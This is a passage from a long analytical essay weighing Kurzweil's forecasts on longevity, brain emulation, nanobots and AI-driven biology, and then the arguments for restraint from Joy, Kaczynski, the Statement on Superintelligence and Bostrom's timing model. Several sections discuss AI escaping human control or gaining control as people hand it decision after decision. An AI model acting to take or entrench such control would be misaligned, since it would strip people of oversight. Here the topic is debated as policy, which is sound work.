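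From about the age of 40, the risk of dying rises exponentially with age, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits it to American men in the 2010s. The yearly death rate at age x is roughly

m(x) = 0.000058 · e^(0.085x)

Each extra year of age therefore raises the risk by about 9 percent, and the risk doubles about every eight years. Now suppose that medical progress lowers death rates at every age by a fraction ρ each year. Someone who starts with a risk of m₀ will face, after t years,

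m = m₀ · e^((0.085 − ρ)t)

If ρ equals 0.085, progress exactly offsets ageing and the person's risk stays the same. Life expectancy as a whole rises by about ρ/0.085 years per year. The table uses continuous rates.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Life expectancy gained per year | One person's risk after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.3 times as high |
| 1.5% | 0.2 years | 2.0 times |
| 2.5% | 0.3 years | 1.8 times |
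| 5% | 0.6 years | 1.4 times |
| 8.5% | 1 year | unchanged |
| 10% | 1.2 years | 0.9 times |

De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, put the threshold at a fall in mortality of about 10 percent a year. The actual rate is far lower. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* covers 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019, where the probability of dying between 75 and 84 fell by 1.4 percent a year for men and 1.6 percent for women. For women between 55 and 74, the yearly fall slowed from 2.1 percent in the 1990s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s.

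The decline would also have to continue. Death rates falling 8.5 percent a year halve every eight years. Heart disease and cancer together cause roughly half of all deaths in rich countries, so the first halving would require something like curing both. The next would require an equal success against whatever people then died of.

De Grey responds with a proposal to repair the body instead of fighting diseases separately. He lists seven kinds of damage that build up in cells and tissues, and proposes a therapy for each. A first set of therapies that added 30 percent to healthy life would give its users about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop a better set. He calculates that if progress held at 10 percent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

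The logic is sound if the first set of therapies works. De Grey proposed testing that by tripling the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal span. In 2004 he thought success was highly likely within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. More than twenty years later nobody has reported such a result, although his field didn't get that money for most of the period. He was more cautious about people, expecting success to take at least 25 years and possibly 100.

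### Mapping and copying a brain

In *The Singularity is Far*, the neuroscientist David Linden (2011) argues against Kurzweil's dates for the brain. He accepts that the mind resides in the brain and that the instruments for studying the brain improve exponentially, but he denies that understanding improves at the same rate. When researchers finished sequencing the human genome, nobody could look at it and see what makes people human. Later insights into how cells switch genes off came mostly from slow work in small laboratories. Linden calls progress in understanding "linear". This can't be a measurement, because understanding has no unit, but the genome is a good example of data accumulating much faster than insight.

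Kurzweil argues from the small size of the genome that the brain's design would fit into about a million lines of code. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers replies that the genome supplies molecular tools rather than a program for the brain, which takes shape as billions of cells interact during development. Even RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids, can be understood only together with the proteins it works with, and biologists had to discover those connections by experiment.

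Kurzweil answered, in *Kurzweil responds to PZ Myers* (2010), that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome and was only showing that its design has limited complexity. That correction is fair, but a design with a short description can still be very hard to work out from the finished brain, so the size of the genome doesn't tell us how long the work will take. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, complained that Kurzweil still had no reason for any particular date.

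Progress in brain mapping gives a better basis for predicting dates. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. To make one, researchers now cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with electron microscopes, trace the neurons with AI and correct the mistakes by hand. The first connectome, published in 1986, was of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. In 2025 a group that included Seattle's Allen Institute published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, a tiny part of its brain.

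From the worm to the fly, the largest complete map doubled in size about every 4.3 years. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would require 19 more doublings. That would take until about 2107 at the old pace, or until 2043 at one doubling a year. Two maps are weak evidence of a trend, but even the faster pace would miss Kurzweil's date for uploading.

Costs have fallen at a similar rate. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, halving about every five years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030, which would require a halving every nine months. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1.

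A map would still not be a working copy. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. Kurzweil has tried something close to this with his father. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts that he keeps 50 boxes of his father's papers and hopes to add DNA from the grave and memories from living people. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him as saying that an early version built from his father's writings was "a little bit like talking to him".

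As Allen and Greaves argued, knowing where each neuron connects is not enough without knowing how it behaves. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and working out behaviour from wiring alone remains an unsolved problem. This weakens Cannon's (2011) reply to Linden. *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* suggests that engineers could scan a brain and reproduce it without understanding it, but they would at least have to know which details to scan, which Zanichelli and colleagues regard as an open question.

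Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to brain emulation. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, neuron by neuron, on the supercomputer Fugaku (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*). No complete map of a mouse cortex exists, so they had to fill in its connections from partial data. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful emulation of the brains of animals with fewer than a million neurons is possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so more money could speed up progress considerably.

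### Robots in the bloodstream

Linden also doubts that nanobots could move through a brain. Kurzweil's nanobots would be seven microns across, about half the width of a neuron's cell body, while the gaps between brain cells are hundreds of times narrower. Linden compares the trip to driving a Volkswagen through a car park full of SUVs standing half an inch apart, with vital cables in the gaps. The nanobots would also need a power source and a way to escape the immune cells that attack foreign objects.

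Kurzweil's robots could stay inside the capillaries, which pass close to almost every neuron. But they would then have to read and stimulate individual neurons through the vessel wall without blocking the blood flow, and nobody has built a device that can do this.

Existing devices are much simpler than Kurzweil's nanobots. In 2018 researchers in China and the United States folded DNA into a tube that opened when it met a protein in tumour blood vessels and released a clotting agent, which shrank tumours in mice. In 2025 a group at MIT attached tiny light-powered electronic devices to immune cells, which carried them through the blood to inflamed parts of mouse brains. The devices then stimulated nearby neurons. The company Synchron has implanted a mesh of electrodes in a vein beside the brain in a few paralysed people, who can use it to control a computer. The mesh picks up the combined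 activity of large groups of neurons and is roughly a thousand times wider than one of Kurzweil's nanobots.

The MIT device shows that electronics can be put into the brain without surgery, at least in mice. But it can't send a neuron's signals to a computer, and connecting the brain to the cloud would require huge numbers of devices that can. Kurzweil once expected nanobots to create virtual reality from inside the brain by the late 2020s, but nothing like that is in human trials.

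### Whether AI can speed up biology

All these trends come from a time when people did the research. Dario Amodei argues in a 2024 essay, also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, that powerful AI would act as a "virtual biologist", designing and directing experiments as well as analysing data. He predicts that it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Lockwood's notes on the essay endorse one of its main arguments, that a small number of scientists make most of the great discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

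Amodei also expects limits. He is very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in one year, because intelligence brings diminishing returns when experiments take time. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei gives no reason why AI would stay near the level of the best humans for so long.

Amodei's tenfold acceleration would be enough for escape velocity, because it would raise the present 1.5 percent a year to 15 percent, well above the 8.5 percent required. But the steps between a discovery and a longer life could reduce that acceleration, and it is unclear by how much.

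The first trials of AI-designed drugs show that testing a drug can take longer than designing it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein involved in a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks it. The company had a candidate in about 18 months, but results from 71 patients took roughly four more years. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than twenty patients, and larger trials have to confirm it.

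Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed AI-discovered drugs in 2024. Between 80 and 90 percent passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, close to the historical average. The number of drugs was small, but the results fit the idea that AI has become good at designing molecules and not yet better at choosing their targets.

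Trials of ageing are also difficult because researchers must wait for people to die. Suppose a trial gives a drug to half of a group of 70-year-old men and a placebo to the other half. The table uses the Gompertz formula and the usual standard of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at 5 percent significance.

| Cut in the death rate | Life expectancy gained | Men needed for a 1-year trial | Men needed for a 5-year trial |
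|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 130,000 | 23,000 |
| 20% | 1.8 years | 30,000 | 5,400 |
| 50% | 6 years | 3,800 | 660 |

The bottom row supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A trial of ordinary size could show within a year that a therapy halved the death rate. With the modest drugs in the upper rows, a five-year trial establishes a gain of less than two years, so researchers would have to run several successful trials side by side for the total gain to match the five years elapsed.

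Even a powerful therapy might take years to have its full effect, and its harms might take longer to appear. Researchers hope to save time by measuring biological age from blood or DNA instead of counting deaths. But they can trust such a measure only after long trials have shown that people whose scores improve also live longer.

AI can help brain mapping more directly, because much of the remaining work is on images that researchers already have. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, for a complete mouse connectome. Taking the images would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the tracing by hand would cost $7–21 billion. Software that traced neurons without mistakes would cut the total cost by more than nine-tenths, but twenty microscopes would still have to run for about five years.

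If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, it will have one to three years to find therapies for ageing, test them and get them to patients before his date for escape velocity. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists, so if it arrives in 2029 they would end between 2034 and 2039. A therapy in wide use by 2032 would almost certainly have to be in human trials already, and no drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people.

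## The case for refusing the transition

Most of the critics discussed so far expect Kurzweil's forecast to fail or to run decades late. Others think he may be roughly right about what machines and medicine will be able to do, but want people to refuse the technology. Some of them fear that it will kill people or escape control, and would have few objections left if someone proved it safe. The rest would refuse even a safe version, because they think people who merged with machines or lived for centuries would lose something more important than they gained.

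### Joy and knowledge-enabled mass destruction

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, when Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had until then thought of such robots as science fiction. He came to expect that computers by 2030 would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, and felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger.

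Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the same three technologies that Kurzweil relies on, because their products, unlike bombs, can copy themselves. A microscopic robot that copied itself every hour would have about a trillion descendants after forty hours, if nothing stopped it and it had enough raw materials. Only governments could build an atomic bomb, because it took plutonium or enriched uranium and closely guarded information. The new technologies don't require rare materials or large factories, and Joy thought individuals would need only knowledge to misuse them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

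The risk of a catastrophe depends heavily on how many people could cause one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people could each release a lethal engineered virus, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10 percent in a year and 63 percent over a decade. If only ten people could do it, the chance over a decade would be one in 10,000.

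Joy considered two other ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger would probably follow those who left. A shield against runaway replicators would be an artificial immune system for the planet, and it might be as dangerous as the replicators because it could attack the living things it was supposed to protect. That left relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

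His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The weapons would have taken an enormous effort to develop, but terrorists and hostile states could then have copied them cheaply, so the United States was safer if they didn't exist. He admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to police than military ones. Inspectors would need access to private companies on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need an ethical code and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

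Joy thought an assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule, was likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, whose book had warned of runaway replicators, argued that nanotechnology factories wouldn't need free-roaming replicators. Engineered viruses are a better example for Joy's argument because viruses already copy themselves.

### Kurzweil on how much to give up

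Kurzweil agreed with much of this. He wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. In his reply, *Promise + Peril* (2000), Kurzweil accepted that some relinquishment was necessary but disputed how much.

| What people would give up | Example | Kurzweil's view |
|---|---|---|
| All modern technology | Theodore Kaczynski's demand | Neither desirable nor feasible |
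| Whole fields | Nanotechnology | Would push the work underground |
| Particular dangerous designs | Machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment | Part of responsible ethics |

He calls the last of these fine-grained relinquishment. One of his examples is the "broadcast architecture", in which a tiny robot has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server instead of carrying them. Cutting off the server would stop the copying. This wouldn't work for ordinary viruses, which carry their own instructions.

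Kurzweil opposes giving up whole fields, first because of the people it would hurt. He asks whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. He also thinks a broad ban would leave dangerous knowledge to terrorists and other irresponsible people, who would continue in secret. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he added that only a totalitarian government could enforce such a ban. The transhumanist philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that would become a dystopia once somebody tried to enforce it.

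Fine-grained relinquishment doesn't stop secret work any more than a full ban does, because a terrorist who would ignore a ban on nanotechnology would also ignore a guideline against self-copying robots. Its advantage is that law-abiding researchers can keep developing defences. Joy could answer that these researchers would also keep spreading the knowledge that makes attacks possible. The disagreement depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more when many people understand a technology, and the answer may differ between biological viruses and software.

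Kurzweil cites computer viruses as evidence that defenders can keep up. He says the damage they do is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and he expects people to respond far more intensely to something deadly. But programmers learned to stop viruses by fixing weaknesses after each of thousands of attacks, and people couldn't learn that way from an attack that killed most of them.

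The charge of tyranny is also a matter of degree. Kurzweil's own proposals include regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance and a difficult compromise over privacy, while Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy his own proposals would cause. Kurzweil went further and said that these technologies "cannot be stopped", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003). If that is true, a broad ban would fail however much tyranny people accepted. Judging whether it is true requires looking at the history of such bans, which both men discuss only briefly.

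### Drifting into dependence

Joy and Kurzweil both quote a passage by Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls the crimes murderous, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. The passage doesn't argue for violence, and readers can assess it without treating Kaczynski as a moral guide.

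The passage describes two possible outcomes if machines become better than people at everything. In one, machines make all the decisions. People would let them make one decision after another because the results were better, so machines could gain control without seizing power or being deliberately given it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complicated for any person to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide.

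In the other outcome, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill everybody else. A kind one would look after them and give them hobbies, and they would have about as much freedom as domestic animals.

This argument is harder to answer than the fear of rebellious robots, because the drift would happen even if every machine did what people asked. Better safety engineering could speed it up, since people delegate more to machines they trust. When Joy put Kurzweil's scenario to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may be true, but in the passage, people get used to each change until they can't go back.

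Kurzweil could answer that people won't depend on outside machines because, in his forecast, they will have merged with them. But he also predicts that the machine part of each person will soon do almost all the thinking. The biological brain would then depend on the machine part much as Kaczynski's humans depend on their machines, unless the machine part is as much the person as the brain is.

In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil again quotes Kaczynski, who claimed that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Advanced medicine, for example, needs chemistry, computing and a rich society to pay for it. Kurzweil agrees that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, but he concludes that people should keep the whole system because its benefits outweigh its harms, whereas Kaczynski concluded that they should abandon it. Fine-grained relinquishment only makes sense if some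 dangerous parts can be separated from the rest.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A much larger group took up the call for restraint on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it:

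- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. A note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

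The first condition is about danger, but the second would still apply if every scientist agreed that a system was safe. Both conditions allow for superintelligence eventually, so people can sign without believing that humans should always remain the most intelligent things on Earth. This may be why people with so little else in common have signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

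Supporters of the call to prohibit superintelligence also give different reasons. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a call for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence unnecessary because controllable tools could bring most of the benefits. Harari's reason would apply even if the danger were small, but it would be weaker if only a superintelligence could find, say, a cure for ageing.

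The most detailed criticism comes from Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He doesn't dismiss the technology, since he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. In a debate with the institute's president, Max Tegmark, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball gave several reasons to oppose a ban:

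- A law would have to define superintelligence, and a plausible definition would also forbid useful systems. He expects that by about 2030 an AI will have largely solved mathematics and will be a better lawyer and programmer than any person, without threatening anyone's survival.
- Researchers can't establish that a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one.
- If only one approved group may do that research, it gains a monopoly over the most powerful technology in the world, which could be dangerous in itself.
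- Governments probably wouldn't cooperate well enough to enforce a ban.

The institute's wording supports the first of these. Its press release defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement says "essentially all". Ball's imagined system might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept and require companies to satisfy independent experts that their systems won't cause them, as drug companies must. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, but he wrongly said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The true history supports his case more strongly, since the drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where the regulator refused to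 approve it without better evidence.

Ball answered that no company can prove a negative. He compared the problem to aviation, where regulators check a plane's parts and the manufacturer's procedures against detailed standards rather than ask for proof that it will never crash. Those standards came from decades of flights and accidents. Nobody could gather the same record for superintelligence if the first serious accident might leave no chance to learn from it, so Ball's comparison seems to support caution at least as much as building.

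Ball's second and third objections are harder to answer. If experts need a working system before they can agree that it is safe, and the ban forbids building one, the first condition might never be met. An exception for research would create the approved group he fears. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi defends the statement as a way for people to learn how many others share their concern before anyone drafts a policy. Tegmark made a similar point about child labour, which reformers opposed before they had a legal definition of "child". Ball objected to the phrase about proving safety first, and said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said never to build superintelligence.

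One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions in advance. Probably none has, although modern medicines come fairly close. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous.

### What a delay would cost

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) turns Kurzweil's question about cancer patients into a numerical argument. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might develop treatments that would have saved most of them.

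At that rate, a one-year delay would result in 62 million deaths, or about 0.75 percent of the 8.3 billion people alive. To save lives on balance, the delay would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.75 percentage points. The table shows how this break-even figure changes if AI could eventually prevent only some of these deaths, and if we also count 100 billion future people who would never live if humanity died out.

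| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even fall in risk, present people only | Break-even fall in risk, with future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 points | 0.06 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.37 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.006 points |

The calculation treats every death as an equal loss and assumes that delaying AI by a year delays its medical benefits by exactly a year. It also assumes that AI is otherwise very likely to succeed. If AI already had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected benefits would halve, and so would the break-even figures.

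Bostrom himself counts years of life, and only for people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that rejuvenation would hold their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97 percent. That astonishing figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. If people valued each future year 3 percent less than the year before, a rate that Bostrom also considers, it would be about 44 percent even with the full 1,400 years.

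The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), P the current risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which safety research lowers it. On Bostrom's assumptions, without discounting, people should keep waiting as long as

rP + m₁ > m₀(1 − P)

The left side is the benefit of another year of safety work, plus a small amount for the ordinary life people enjoy meanwhile. The right side is the loss from people dying during the wait. The next table shows the resulting delays.

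| Time for the risk to halve | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 50% | none | none | 25 years |
| 10 years | 26% | none | 10 years | 18 years |
| 5 years | 15% | 2 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| 1 year | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the model's optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting hardly helps if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Joy's essay cites a philosopher's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of human extinction and Kurzweil's "better than even chance" of survival. Neither figure is about superintelligence alone, but for risks of that size the model's optimal wait ranges from none to about ten years, depending on the pace of safety research.

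Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He often recommends developing it quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He agrees with Ball that researchers must build in order to learn, but his plan requires companies to stop just when their product becomes most valuable. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

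In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Future generations were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and counting them would justify much longer delays. Bostrom states the restriction openly, and he says in a note to the online version that an overall judgment would have to consider other important factors. Haggstrom replies that policymakers may use the conclusion and ignore the restriction.

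He also doubts that most people want what the model maximises. Many would refuse even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in exchange for a thousand years of life, and Bostrom says nothing about asking for their consent. Bostrom does acknowledge that people dislike gambling with their lives, and that few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Allowing for this lengthens the recommended delays somewhat. Bostrom also accepts that an 80-year-old with heart disease has far more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old.

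All these figures assume that rejuvenation will follow soon after superintelligence. The slow trials and difficult biology described earlier make that uncertain, but they would reduce the harm from delaying superintelligence only if the treatments never came. If the treatments took twenty years to arrive after superintelligence, a one-year delay would still deprive people of a year of their benefits.

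### Limits and the meaning of a life

The argument against delay is much weaker for people who don't want the extra centuries. In *Enough* (2003), the American writer Bill McKibben argues that limits give human lives much of their meaning. He describes running a marathon, where the effort matters because the runner might fail. If parents had chosen genes that gave their daughter extraordinary endurance, she could never be sure whether her success was her own or the laboratory's. The same doubt would spoil her love of music if they had chosen genes for musical talent.

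McKibben accepts most existing medicine, including gene therapy that treats a sick patient. He wants to stop before parents redesign their children or people abolish death, because he thinks human life in rich countries is already good enough. Joy's main concern is danger, but he makes a similar argument. He suggests that near-immortality may not be the best utopia to aim for, and that people might do better to seek happiness through concern for one another.

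Kurzweil answers in *The Singularity Is Near* that going beyond limits is what makes people human. Past improvements support him up to a point, since people who live to 80 don't seem to find life emptier than people who died at 40 did. An enhanced runner could also find a harder race. But McKibben is more concerned with whether the achievement would be the runner's own, and a harder race wouldn't remove that doubt. Nobody chooses their genes now either, though, and a naturally gifted runner can still take pride in training. With enhancement, another person would have chosen the genes for a purpose, which could put the child under pressure to fulfil it.

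That objection applies mainly to choices parents make for their children. It has less force against adults who choose to change themselves, as people who get Kurzweil's brain implants would. McKibben's worry about immortality still applies to adults, but we have no evidence about how a person would feel after 300 years of good health. Haggstrom mentions that Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) defends the possibility of a meaningful life after AI has removed scarcity and work, but he suspects that most readers would find its scenarios repellent.

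### Dignity and equal rights

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, objects to treating the body as raw material for improvement. He thinks people take life seriously because they know it will end, and that love, courage and raising children depend on being mortal. In his view, a society of people who never aged would have little reason to make room for the young. He also thinks that widespread revulsion at a practice such as human cloning can express wisdom that people can't fully put into words.

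Dignity is hard to define precisely. Reason's *On Human Dignity* reports a lecture in which Kass admitted that discussions of dignity were not known "for their concreteness", and criticizes him for not defining it either. But justice is also hard to define, and people don't conclude from this that it doesn't exist. Revulsion is a poorer guide than dignity, because many people once felt it towards interracial marriage.

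Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who served on Kass's council, argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on the belief that all people share an essence that matters more than differences in beauty, intelligence or skin colour. He calls this essence Factor X and doesn't reduce it to any single ability. If some people redesigned themselves, they might lose it and claim superior rights. Joy similarly warns that splitting humanity into unequal species would threaten the equality on which democracy depends.

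Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, calls Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben bioconservatives and replies to two of their fears: that becoming posthuman would be degrading in itself, and that posthumans would threaten ordinary people. He thinks dignity doesn't require being human in the present sense, and that societies can respect both humans and posthumans. Modern people, with their medicine and machines, might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, and they haven't lost their dignity.

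First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”* rejects this comparison because hunter-gatherers were fully human and so are we. That doesn't explain why biological sameness should matter more than the ability to think, suffer and care about others. A different weakness in the comparison is that Fukuyama is worried about people with vastly different abilities living at the same time, whereas the hunter-gatherers of the distant past never had to share a country with us.

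Present societies give equal rights to people whose abilities differ greatly, so equal rights don't require equal ability. But a rough equality of power has helped support those rights. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with the help of others. This would not be true between unenhanced people and someone with a million times their intelligence. Bostrom gives good reasons why posthumans ought to respect ordinary people, but Fukuyama fears that they won't, so much of Fukuyama's argument depends on the danger posthumans would pose. Kass, by contrast, would object to agelessness even if every posthuman behaved perfectly.

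Dignity can also mean a quality that some people have more of than others, such as composure or nobility of character, and an enhancement might increase or reduce it. Bostrom takes this idea from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, but The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that he ignores Kolnai's further question of whether dignity depends on a moral order suited to human beings. Without such an order, it is hard to say what would make an enhancement good for anyone, except that somebody wanted it.

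### Religious objections

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Catholic document on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, teaches that people have equal worth, whatever their abilities, because God created them in his image. If this is true, a machine or an enhanced person with a million times the intelligence of an ordinary human would have no claim to higher rank. The document also says that human intelligence involves a body, relationships and a search for truth, so a system that performed every task better than a human still wouldn't have the same kind of intelligence.

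*Antiqua et Nova* mentions speculation about superintelligence and extreme longevity, but it doesn't call for a halt to AI. It treats technology as a proper use of human creativity and warns that expecting from a machine what people should seek from God is idolatry. Pope Francis had already warned, in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, that people who refuse to accept any limit risk falling under the control of their own technology. He also asked governments to agree on a binding treaty on AI.

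Some religious leaders have gone further by signing the Statement on Superintelligence. According to Hardin, they include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the American evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Kim wants clear moral limits on the development of superintelligent machines. Moore calls them dangerous, immoral and unnecessary, so proving them safe would answer only part of his objection.

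A nonbeliever can reject the foundation of these arguments and still accept that worth doesn't depend on intelligence. Religious belief also doesn't always lead to refusal. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, holds that people may use technology to help bring about the transformation their faith promises.

### Lanier on inevitability

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, criticises what he calls cybernetic totalism in "One Half a Manifesto" (2000) and later books. This is the belief that people are best understood as computers and that a technological transformation is coming more or less by itself. He argues that engineers and companies choose what to build, and that they hide those choices and escape responsibility for them when they describe the result as inevitable. He doesn't ask for a ban, but anyone who does must first persuade people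 that they have a choice.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) mostly defends the trends. Lanier had pointed out that dinosaurs didn't keep getting bigger forever, and Kurzweil answers that larger size isn't always an advantage, whereas more computing for the same money always is. He attributes much of Lanier's scepticism to an "engineer's pessimism" that comes from struggling with today's problems. His reply concerns whether computing will keep improving. Lanier's complaint about responsibility would stand even if all the trends held until 2045, because cheaper computing gives people more options but doesn't settle which ones they should take.

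Kurzweil gives an example of such a choice in the same reply. Lanier had complained that programs responded more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier, despite much faster computers. Kurzweil answers that users keep asking for more features, and that the delays would quickly disappear if users were willing to do without them.

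## People who would not join, and who may decide for them

Lanier insists that people have a choice about merging with machines, and most Americans say they would refuse. Kurzweil expects them to change their minds one small step at a time, and predicts that the law will protect anyone who doesn't. But people may also give in because their rivals have enhanced themselves, and those who hold out may have little say in how the world is run.

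### What people say about brain implants

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (2016) gives the most detailed figures. Digital Trends reports that Pew polled 4,726 adults. Before being asked about brain chips, respondents read that doctors were developing them for people with an illness or disability, and that healthy people might one day use them to get "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". About a third wanted one and two-thirds didn't. Similarly, 35 percent wanted synthetic blood that would make them faster and stronger. More people wanted gene editing to give a baby a much lower risk of serious disease, with 48 percent in favor and 50 percent against.

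Pew asked about brain chips again in November 2021, polling 10,260 adults, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. Pew Research Center published the results in *AI and Human Enhancement*. In the new wording, the chip would let people "far more quickly and accurately process information".

| Answer about brain chips | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
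| Would want one | 32% | 20% |
| Would not want one | 66% | 78% |
| No different from other ways people better themselves | 46% | 35% |
| Meddles with nature and crosses a line | 51% | 63% |
| People would use them before anyone fully understood the effects | 74% | 78% |

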